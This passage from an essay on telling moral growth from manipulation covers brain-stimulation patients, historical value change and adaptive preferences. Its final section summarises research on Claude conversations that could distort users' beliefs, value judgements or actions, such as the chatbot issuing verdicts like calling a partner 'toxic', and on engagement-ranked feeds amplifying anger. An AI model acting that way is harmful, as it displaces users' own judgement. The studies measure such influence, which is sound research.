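In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik, with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discussed a much milder case. The patient, a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety, had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives the results.

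| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He explained that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people's moods should be able to rise and fall so that good events can feel good. Pearce prefers gradients of bliss to a uniform maximum for a similar reason. The man gave in, but he eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

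He made his request at 3 volts, when he was roughly normal by his own ratings, so it would be hard to dismiss as a product of euphoria. He had also tried 5 volts and found it too much, which suggests that he wanted a particular level of stimulation and would not have kept raising the voltage indefinitely. But a few minutes at 4 volts may have made an ordinary mood seem poor by comparison.

Doctors disagree about how often such requests will escalate. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that patients will demand more and more current if doctors stimulate the reward system. Schlaepfer, who treats depression that way, replied that his team had never seen hypomania, a mild form of mania, when stimulating one reward pathway. He said that at worst, too much current made patients tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both could be right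 about their own patients, because the effects depend heavily on where the electrode is.

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a starker refusal. A young woman with OCD still had her compulsions after her operation, but at one stimulation setting she suddenly felt very happy. She begged him to leave it there. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

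Both doctors appealed to the purpose of medicine, and neither had to claim that the patients' wishes were not really their own. Synofzik and his colleagues found no convincing objection in principle to raising people's happiness by stimulation, but they objected that it was expensive, risked severe harm and had not been shown to benefit the patient. A surgeon can likewise decline to reshape a healthy nose without doubting that the patient sincerely wants the change. So we can't infer from these refusals that approval given under stimulation is worthless.

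### The man who chose the manic state

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) reports the case that bears most directly on endorsement. A 62-year-old man had received brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later he was in a manic state that a mood stabiliser did not relieve. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him incompetent to make decisions. When they adjusted the stimulator, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight, but he could no longer get out of bed, and no setting in between avoided both problems.

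One patient with brain stimulation could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, mentally clear but barely able to move, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, able to move about and do daily tasks but manic. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because he was competent then. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

The procedure resembles the one at Lena's imaginary clinic, which restored her old values before she decided whether to keep the new ones. The man had lived in both states, and he chose between them while in the one where his judgement was better. I don't know of a better real example of start-to-end endorsement. The case also shows that a clear-headed person can approve of becoming someone whose judgement he would not trust.

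But he may not have approved of his manic values. Like Gandhi, he accepted a package, and its obvious attraction was being able to move. If surgeons could have offered him movement without mania, he would presumably have taken it. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he might have felt authentic under stimulation and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything the patient said.

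His choice also bound his later self, as the young Russian tried to do with his land. If the manic man asked to leave the ward, his doctors would have to decide whether his earlier choice still held. They could switch the stimulation off from time to time and ask whether he still agreed with it, though he would have to spend some days in bed each time. That would protect him better than a single decision, since he might find life on the ward much worse than he had expected.

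### Why the two verdicts can conflict

A patient's judgement with the device on can conflict with her judgement with it off, because the current may alter the moods and desires she judges by. Philosophers disagree about which judgement should count. David DeGrazia and others accept the patient's judgement after the change, provided that she knows how the change came about and approves of that too. Ruth's contentment at fifty would meet this standard. A stricter view requires the patient's approval beforehand, which could prevent a severely depressed woman from recovering if she was too hopeless to want to.

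Instead of following either rule, Leentjens's team let the man decide in whichever state he could understand his situation and weigh the options, which was the unstimulated one. For a patient with severe depression, it might be the stimulated one. Mayberg's first patient felt a sudden calm when the current reached the right spot, and compared it to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. The feeling vanished as soon as the current stopped. If her illness distorted how she saw her future, her judgment would be less reliable with the device off than with it on.

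This seems a sensible approach in a hospital, but it works only where one state damages the patient's judgement. The happy woman with OCD may have understood that her compulsions remained and still preferred to be happy. Ruth can also understand and weigh information. Both would pass a test of competence, but the test wouldn't show whether the happiness had changed what they counted as a good life.

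Some of these cases differ in whether the person agreed beforehand to the change. The woman with the thalamic electrode agreed to treatment for her pain, but not to a compulsion that took over her day. People treated for OCD usually want the treatment to change what motivates them. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* points out that stimulation might even strengthen desires that a person endorses but that are too weak to motivate her. The electrode would then help her live by the values she already had.

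Stimulation is harder to reverse than an off switch suggests. The current can stop in a second, but habits and debts remain, and an addiction to shopping might too. Patients also often can't adjust the stimulator themselves. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) notes that people can stop taking a pill or ignore a therapist's advice, but depend largely on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. The happy woman could not keep her setting, and a patient who came to dislike his might have to wait for an appointment.

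### Feeling like oneself again

Some patients say that the stimulated self is the real one. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 people. One said of having the device switched on, "I am back again: I can feel myself again." Another felt as if they had suddenly fallen in love. A third became happier and less anxious, but also "somewhat more indifferent". *Becoming more oneself?*, based on interviews with 18 patients, discusses how hard it is to define a change of personality in someone with a psychiatric disorder.

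By contrast, *Losing Meaning* mentions patients who felt alienated or "like a robot" after stimulation. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives spoke of new irritability, selfishness or tearfulness. Some of these changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. Some exaggerated traits that had already appeared during the illness.

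The difference may be partly due to the disease. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that personality change is often an unwanted side effect in movement disorders but may be part of recovery from OCD, since people freed from obsessive thoughts can act more as they want to. This is plausible, and it would explain why some families welcome a change in personality that others complain about.

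Still, patients who say "I am myself again" are judging with the device on. Like the people Newman, Bloom and Knobe surveyed, they may say this because they approve of the change. Their statement would be better evidence if what they care about now matched what they cared about before the illness began. A relative who knew the patient then could help to check this, but might also prefer the patient to be easier to live with.

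Leentjens and colleagues think the important question is whether a patient finds a change in their life story and values disruptive or liberating. They consider the change itself less important, because divorce and widowhood also change people's life stories and values. Their test takes the patient's experience seriously, but it is too lenient on its own, because mania often feels liberating.

### How much the cases can support

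The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues argue that claims that brain stimulation changes people's personalities rest on thin evidence. The literature supports them, as philosophers have written a great deal about a few patients. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed 77 works, of which 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and the like, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

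Measurements of personality change after brain stimulation don't agree. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of ways to assess personality change, cites a study by Houeto and colleagues in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. Another study by the same researchers used a different instrument and found no change in traits.

Clinicians replied to Gilbert in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. They emphasise that Parkinson's disease itself alters mood, personality and thinking, and that its treatments can too. Some changes that families blame on the electrode may therefore come from the disease, but the disease could also hide a change that the electrode caused. Drugs are another possible cause, since *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* links common Parkinson's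 medicines with impulsivity and apathy.

More recent work suggests that dramatic cases are unusual. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) calls changes in personality and identity uncommon and typically mild, temporary and manageable. But doctors who reviewed the records of 82 patients with stimulators found that the stimulation had caused elevated mood in nine of them (11%).

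Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 32 people with Parkinson's disease, and a close relative of each, whether the patient's personality had changed since treatment began. Seventeen of the patients had brain stimulation and 15 received a drug through a pump. The relatives' answers are a useful check on those of the patients, whose standards may have shifted, and the pump group helps separate the effects of electrodes from those of intensive treatment in general. But a group of 17 can easily miss a rare effect. If stimulation drastically changed 5% of patients, there would be about a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) that a group of 17 included none of them.

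The questionnaire they used also measures broad traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is. A man could become more outgoing and still love the same people, or stop caring about his children while his traits stay the same. The mania of Leentjens's patient is also hard to interpret, because his chaotic spending may have come from a loss of self-control rather than from new values.

The woman with the sore finger shows that a person can neglect nearly everything else to pursue stimulation and still, at times, ask for help to stop. Her case doesn't show how many people would do the same, and journals are more likely to publish a case like hers than one in which a patient's tremor improved uneventfully. Leentjens and colleagues warn of this bias and mention a proposal for central registers of every patient who receives stimulation for an unproven use. Such registers could record patients'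 judgments of their settings as well as their symptoms. Synofzik asked his patient about well-being and anxiety at each voltage. A doctor could also ask, at each voltage, which setting the patient would choose for the coming year, and ask again when the year was over.

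## Historical changes in moral values and adaptive preferences

A society's values may take generations to change, so only historical records cover the whole process. We can use these records to check tests that might separate growth from manipulation. A good test should pass changes that nearly everyone now regards as progress and fail those that nearly everyone regards as corruption. Philosophers' favourite example of progress is the abolition of slavery. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* suggests that abolition counts as moral progress if anything does.

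Checking a test against historical cases has limits, because we judge the outcomes by values that the same history gave us. Still, a test would be hard to take seriously if it classed abolition as manipulation or the Nazi persecution of the Jews as legitimate value change.

### How Britain turned against slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the mid-eighteenth century. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, he came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Newton knew better than almost anyone what happened on the ships, so new facts can't easily explain his change of mind.

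The organised campaign against the British slave trade began in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the timing largely to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Within a few years, campaigners had spread pamphlets, poems and sermons across Britain, and people of all classes were boycotting slave-grown sugar. About 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, according to a synopsis at Blackwell's of a history of the campaign. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then held the movement back (HistPhil, 2023). Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

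Anderson doubts that argument alone could have achieved this. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), she describes how slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Many sincerely believed it. Even slavery's opponents could reason badly when they had only one another to talk to. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but thought slaves should wait decades for freedom so that their owners would not go bankrupt.

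In Anderson's view, enslaved people provided evidence that such debates lacked. Slaves kept escaping to the North, but no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. Some who escaped published accounts of their lives, and those who remained broke tools or left the plantation without a pass. Anderson thinks moral rules are ones everybody could agree to live by, so each act of resistance was evidence that the rules of slavery were not moral ones. Resistance also disrupted ordinary business, which made it harder for powerful people to keep discussing slavery without acting.

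Thieves also try to escape from prison, and this doesn't make laws against theft unjust. In *A epistemologia da justiça*, Anderson (2024) proposes a narrower test, under which a system of rules is unjust if it depends on coercion or on false or misleading claims and would lose its support without them. Most thieves want the law to protect their own belongings, so laws against theft could keep wide support even if everyone knew the facts. Slavery is unjust by this test because it could not have kept the support of the enslaved without coercion or false claims.

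Resistance can also change people's behaviour by frightening them. In 1791 enslaved people in Haiti killed their masters and burned down their mansions, and International Socialism argues that moral histories of abolition ignore the fear this caused. A large revolt in Jamaica began in December 1831, less than two years before Parliament abolished slavery. A member of Parliament who voted for abolition because he feared another revolt had learned that slavery was dangerous, but not necessarily that it was wrong.

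Historians also disagree about the role of economic interest in abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as its economic value declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still very valuable when Parliament banned the trade. Drescher's evidence is compatible with a less direct role for economic interest. Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that the campaign could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative, because until then people found it hard to imagine doing without slavery. On this view, economic change removed an excuse for slavery, which allowed the moral argument to have more effect.

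Parliament also protected the owners' interests. The 1833 law paid them £20 million in compensation and paid the enslaved nothing. It made most of the people it freed keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838, which resembled the delay Condorcet had recommended.

Emancipation then provided new evidence about whether free labour could work. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, calls such changes "experiments in living" and argues that they are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. In Jamaica, planters pointed to falling sugar production as proof that emancipation had failed. Many freed people had left the plantations to farm their own land and had no reason to judge emancipation by sugar production.

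The history of abolition supports Anderson's claim that argument alone wasn't enough, but one case can't show that moral progress always needs more than argument. In 1835 an argument shook William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder in South Carolina, and he later freed the people he had owned. Still, a test that accepted only value changes produced entirely by reasons would reject British abolition as a whole.

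### Shame and the end of footbinding

Moral arguments may have done even less to end footbinding. For centuries, Chinese families bound young girls' feet so tightly that they became permanently deformed. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How to stamp out evil*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that the practice survived every moral appeal and disappeared only when national honour suddenly seemed at stake.

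Appiah told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code. According to The Independent's *The Honour Code*, by the 1890s reformers in the imperial civil service could no longer believe that China did not need other countries' respect, and they came to see footbinding as shameful. The practice then disappeared within decades. Yet few Chinese people had doubted that tiny feet were beautiful, as Kirkus Reviews notes, so the reformers did not have to start by changing what people admired.

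In 1996, the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained the speed of the change by treating footbinding as a convention. Suppose a mother rates the harm of her daughter's suffering at 3 and the harm of failing to marry her off at 10. If the daughter's chance of marrying with natural feet is p, the expected harm of leaving her feet unbound is 10(1 − p), which is lower than 3 only if p is above 70%. When almost every family insists on bound feet, p is low, so even a mother who hates the practice will bind her daughter's feet. Reformers solved this problem by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within such a society, p was close to 100%.

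On Mackie's account, many families could have given up footbinding without changing their values, since they had always disliked hurting their daughters. Other causes probably mattered too. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed elderly village women, argued in 2017 that footbinding kept girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it declined when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work.

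But if shame was the main cause of the change, the reformers might have been just as eager to abolish a harmless custom that foreigners sneered at. Shame can also support terrible practices, since some families kill daughters they believe have dishonoured them. Shame is therefore poor evidence that a change is an improvement, even when the change is one.

But people can keep a value for better reasons than the ones that led them to it. A father who left his daughter's feet unbound to protect China's reputation could watch her run, see her marry, and conclude that his grandmother's generation had crippled girls for nothing. If foreigners later began to admire tiny feet, he would still refuse to bind his granddaughter's. A test based only on how the change began would miss this. A better test would also cover what now keeps the value in place and whether people would give it up if the original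 pressure disappeared.

### A decline in small steps

The persecution of Jews in Nazi Germany also developed in steps, and many people accepted each one. A law of April 1933 dismissed most Jewish civil servants. In 1935 the regime took away Jews' citizenship and forbade them to marry other Germans. In November 1938 it organised a pogrom. In the autumn of 1941 it made Jews wear a yellow star and began deporting them from Germany.

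The American journalist Milton Mayer lived in a German town in the early 1950s and befriended ten former Nazis. In *They Thought They Were Free* (1955), he also describes talking to a language scholar who had not resisted the Nazis. The scholar said each measure was only a little worse than the one before, so people kept waiting for one great shock that would make everyone resist together. He realised how far things had gone when he heard his small son use an anti-Jewish insult.

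This account closely resembles Gandhi's series of pills, but it is also convenient for a man explaining why he did nothing. Ten acquaintances and a scholar are also not a representative sample of Germans. Mayer could directly observe, however, that most of the ten still thought well of much of the regime years after its defeat. He thought only the teacher saw Nazism in any way as he did.

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, uses post-war interrogations to study a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen men accepted at first. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but most continued. Many were sick or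 distressed that evening, and Browning found that later killings came more easily to them.

At least some of the men could therefore have corrected course, in the sense of being free to stop, when it mattered most. Browning explains their conduct partly by conformity, since refusing meant leaving the unpleasant work to one's comrades. Some may never have approved of the killing and only got used to doing something they still disliked, so a record of what people went along with can't show whether their values had changed.

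Like the abolitionists, the Nazis used mass meetings, printed propaganda and appeals to the nation's good name, and in both cases many people ended up ashamed of attitudes they had once taken for granted. But British planters could publish replies and lobby Parliament, whereas the Nazis banned rival parties and imprisoned critics within months of taking power. Abolitionists also brought the victims' testimony to the public, while the Nazis removed Jews from newspapers, professions and finally the streets.

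Anderson's essay on justice explains why excluding victims matters so much. She cites research in which babies too young to talk show concern for anyone in distress, and argues that an unjust system usually needs an ideology to block such responses. The ideology may present the victims as murderous enemies, so that cruelty looks like courage. Or the system may keep the victims dirty and helpless, so that they arouse disgust and contempt, and then claim that this condition is part of their nature. Both methods depend on misleading people, so accurate information about the victims tends to weaken such systems.

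| Question about the change | British abolition | End of footbinding | Persecution in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did many people accept it as it happened? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do most people now approve of it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did those who suffered from the practice or policy have a public voice? | Partly, through testimony and revolt | Very little | No |
| Could people openly defend the other side? | Yes | Largely | No |
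| Did it depend on lies about its victims? | No | No | Yes |

Acceptance at the time doesn't separate these cases. Present approval does, but people today might have judged the cases the opposite way if Germany had won the war. The questions about public voice and lies are more useful, though the campaign against footbinding does poorly on the first, because girls whose families bound their feet had little part in the reformers' debates.

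### Who has to be heard

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that societies make moral progress by solving problems, and that an ideal conversation settles what counts as a problem and a solution. The conversation must include everyone affected, its participants must not rely on factual mistakes, and each must seek an outcome the others can live with. No real society can hold such a conversation, but we can ask which change would have brought a society closer to the results of one.

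Slavery seems bound to fail this test, because an owner would have to listen to the people he owned and look for an arrangement they could accept. The test concerns what people would have agreed to under better conditions, so abolition passes even though many who voted for it acted from fear or self-interest. The eighteenth-century man who refused rights to black people because women might demand them next would also have to justify his refusal to both groups.

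In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe conditions that distort moral thinking. They argue that human moral psychology is flexible. People tend to limit their concern to their own group when they see outsiders as a source of disease, violence or ruthless competition, and can extend it more widely when they feel safe. The threat doesn't have to be real, so leaders can cause moral decline by inventing one, as the Nazis did.

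Buchanan and Powell count extending moral standing to more people as one important form of moral progress. They also count dropping pointless prohibitions and reasoning better about existing principles. They do not offer a single definition of progress that covers every case. Their account is most useful for identifying warning signs, such as a change in values that depends on exaggerated fear of a minority.

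Kitcher's procedure is not morally neutral, because it requires people to care about what others can accept. An aristocrat who thinks sympathy for inferiors is a weakness would reject its rules from the start. It seems reasonable to overrule him, but doing so relies on a moral commitment of our own. The procedure also needs spokespeople for infants, animals and future generations, who cannot say what they would accept.

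Someone may also take part fully and still speak in favour of her own low position. A woman whose mother bound her feet might sincerely defend binding and insist on it for her daughter. Including her is still better than leaving her out, but her approval may result from the practice she is judging.

### Preferences adjusted to few options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. Suppose a girl wants to study, but her village school refuses girls, and within a few years she says that she would rather stay at home. Elster describes this as a causal process that happens without the person's awareness and relieves the frustration of wanting something she can't have.

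Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which someone deliberately changes her wants. For example, a violinist who injures her hand may decide to learn to love teaching. Elster notes that character planners tend to find more good in what they can have, whereas people with sour grapes tend to find fault with what they can't. He also suggests that a preference that would reverse once the option became available was probably adaptive. By this test, the girl's preference was sour grapes if she would rush back to school when it opened to girls.

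The test works less well after a long adjustment. A woman of sixty who has never learned to read might stay at home even if the school welcomed her, because she has grandchildren to look after and would find the lessons humiliating. Her preference no longer depends on her exclusion from school, but that exclusion may still have caused it.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), gives less weight to how a preference arose. She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than men received and with no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought that was just how things were. Nussbaum compares such lives with a list of central human capabilities, including bodily health, education in the use of one's mind, and some control over one's surroundings. If a person lacks one of these, her contentment doesn't show that society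 has treated her justly.

Using Nussbaum's list of capabilities produces clear results, but it gives the list more authority than a woman's own opinion. Nussbaum tries to limit this danger by asking governments to make the capabilities available without forcing people to use them, so a woman with enough food may still fast for religious reasons.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) considers both how a preference formed and whether it is good for the person. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect to change under better ones. She warns against concluding that a woman with such a preference can't think for herself. A wife who eats last may believe she deserves less, or she may have worked out that complaining would leave her worse off than eating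 less does. An aid worker can't tell which is true without talking to her.

In a 2009 article, Donald Bruckner argued that a person can have good reason to act on an adaptive preference, one she formed by adjusting to what was possible, if she would endorse it on reflection. Everyone has to give up some hopes, such as becoming an astronaut or marrying a particular person, and most people are better off when they stop minding. It would be strange to tell the injured violinist that her love of teaching doesn't count because she would never have acquired it with a healthy hand.

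Bruckner explains why a preference's origin isn't enough to discredit it. But reflection is a weak safeguard for someone whose options have been narrow since childhood, because she has little else to compare her life with. Judith, whose parents taught her to feel sick whenever she doubted their religion, might reflect carefully and still endorse a life spent avoiding doubt.

Many people find the preferences of the girl outside the school objectionable even though she came to approve of them. Nobody set out to change what she wanted, so an account of manipulation would not explain the objection. Her preferences may also pass tests of whether a value is a person's own, if nobody bypassed her reasoning. The problem seems to be that the village gave boys an opportunity and denied it to her. We can object to this without claiming that she is mistaken about what she wants, and the remedy is to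 open the school to her rather than to overrule her.

That reply doesn't fully cover Helen, because for years her quartet would presumably have welcomed her back. Nobody had limited her options, so giving her more wouldn't have changed much. If her later preferences are objectionable, it must be for another reason, perhaps that so little remained that could have made her reconsider.

### Whether victors can judge

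Later generations usually approve of the changes that produced them. If slavery had survived, schools might now teach that abolitionism was a dangerous, sentimental movement that nearly ruined the colonies in the 1790s, and most pupils would believe it. The approval of people who grew up after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change was progress. Ruth's approval of her electrode has the same weakness, although in the historical case nobody alive remembers life before the change.

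The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the overall pattern of history provides better evidence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies have gradually converged on liberal values, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

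Huemer considers explanations that don't involve moral truth. Genes can't have changed fast enough to end American segregation in the 1960s. Economic change might explain why slavery ended, but he thinks it would be a great coincidence if unrelated causes had also promoted votes for women, discredited torture and made war seem less glorious. He concludes that moral realism explains the pattern best, and that people converge on liberalism, as they converge in the sciences, because it is roughly correct.

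The strength of this argument depends on whether the trends are independent. Huemer lists nine issues on which attitudes have moved in a liberal direction. If each was equally likely to move either way and none affected the others, the chance that all nine would move in a liberal direction is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. If one common cause moved them all together, the chance is 1 in 2.

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that the trends are closely connected. Opponents of slavery often attacked racism too, and later movements for equality borrowed one another's arguments and tactics. Countries also influenced each other through example, negotiation and force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was a joint response to the Second World War, so the countries that adopted it did not reach the same conclusion independently. Growing wealth, trade and education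 gave many societies similar problems and made similar solutions attractive. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* likewise claims that rising wealth explains changes in values much better than slow moral learning.

Huemer could reply that these causes helped people notice moral truths, as better telescopes helped astronomers. But we can test a telescope independently, and it is less clear how to test whether wealth helps people notice moral truths or just changes their tastes. Hopster adds that people's wish to be consistent can explain much moral reasoning even if there are no moral truths to discover. Someone who condemns dog fighting may come to condemn factory farming because she can't find a relevant difference. As Hopster admits, consistency can also lead people to narrow their concern, so he needs the other causes to explain why their concern so often widened.

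The history of abolition raises another problem for Huemer. 80,000 Hours reports Brown's argument that many civilisations had some critics of slavery, but a lasting and successful moral campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns to have arisen independently. A realist can plausibly answer that powerful people had strong reasons to suppress the truth. If so, convergence may depend on who holds power. Britain later used its navy against other countries' slave ships, and if a society committed to slavery had become as powerful, values might have converged on accepting slavery instead.

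Hopster's reply shows only that later agreement can have causes other than moral truth, not that abolition was anything less than progress. To reduce the influence of the victors' upbringing, we can give more weight to people who had lived under both arrangements and were free to choose between them. Former slaves who had worked for wages knew both conditions, and hardly any asked to go back. Anderson compares slaves who fled north with free workers who stayed there. This evidence comes from the period itself, so what later schools taught could not have influenced it.

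Such comparisons also have limits. A person can choose freely between two lives only if she can still see what is good in each. If a society of people like Helen lived beside one like ours, some of us might move there for the pleasant feeling, and none of those who moved would come back.

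## Observations of recommender systems and chatbots in use

The companies that run chatbots and recommender systems can record what each user saw and what she did next, so they often know what a particular person read or heard before she changed her mind. Historians rarely have this information. Such records could show slow influence on people's values while it is happening.

### A week of conversations with Claude

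In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that don't fit their own values, or act in ways that don't express those values.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Or it could distort her action by drafting a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time.

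People's values are seldom clear from transcripts, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they defined this potential as moderate if a user regularly asked Claude to decide what was right, and severe if she systematically handed her moral judgement over to it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

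The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret, in every conversation with at least moderate potential.

| What could be distorted | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

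About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the conversations that could distort value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them.

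Anthropic concludes in its summary of the research that these users are not being passively manipulated, because they give up their judgement voluntarily. This fairly describes how the conversations begin. But a woman who asks whether her husband treated her badly may also pick up new standards for how husbands should behave from the answers, which she didn't ask for.

The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect it only if users expressed regret in the same conversation.

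The definition also has trouble with slow change. Suppose a woman consults Claude about her marriage every week for two years and gradually comes to value independence more than loyalty. If Claude then advises her to leave, the advice fits the values she now has, so by this definition her judgement is authentic. The researchers recognise that small distortions can compound, and compare this to how people can lose themselves in a relationship for decades. But they examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone through such a change.

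### What users' ratings can show

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs of actual distortion, the share was above average for beliefs but below average for value judgements and actions.

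The higher and lower ratings come from different conversations, and nobody asked the same users again, so the ratings don't show that people like having their values influenced at first and regret it later. The researchers also used regret as a sign of actual distortion, so some of the low ratings result from how they identified these cases. People with distorted beliefs mostly kept them, which may be why they still approved.

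Developers often train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, so users' approval can affect how a chatbot behaves. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or increase it much. This model didn't strongly favour answers that take over people's judgement, but it offered little protection against them.

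The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year. The cause could be new models, a change in who rates conversations, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal troubles.

Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which made the research possible. Outsiders don't have access to the conversations, so the results are hard to check. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists *Who's in Charge?* among its posters for 2026, so outside reviewers have presumably examined the methods, though not the transcripts. Claude models rated Claude's own conversations and may share its blind spots. If they all rate calling a selfish husband toxic as sensible, they may miss cases where that label replaces a user's own judgement. The researchers have published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots. The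 results don't flatter Anthropic, which is some reason to trust them. But at best they show how often Claude behaved in ways that could influence people's values, not whether it changed them.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, such as by clicking, replying or lingering. The posts that hold someone's attention may not be the ones she wants to see.

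*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown the person, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. People wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see its political choices less, by 0.18.

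The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Giving people what they ask for might therefore protect them from some influences while making it harder to reconsider their politics.

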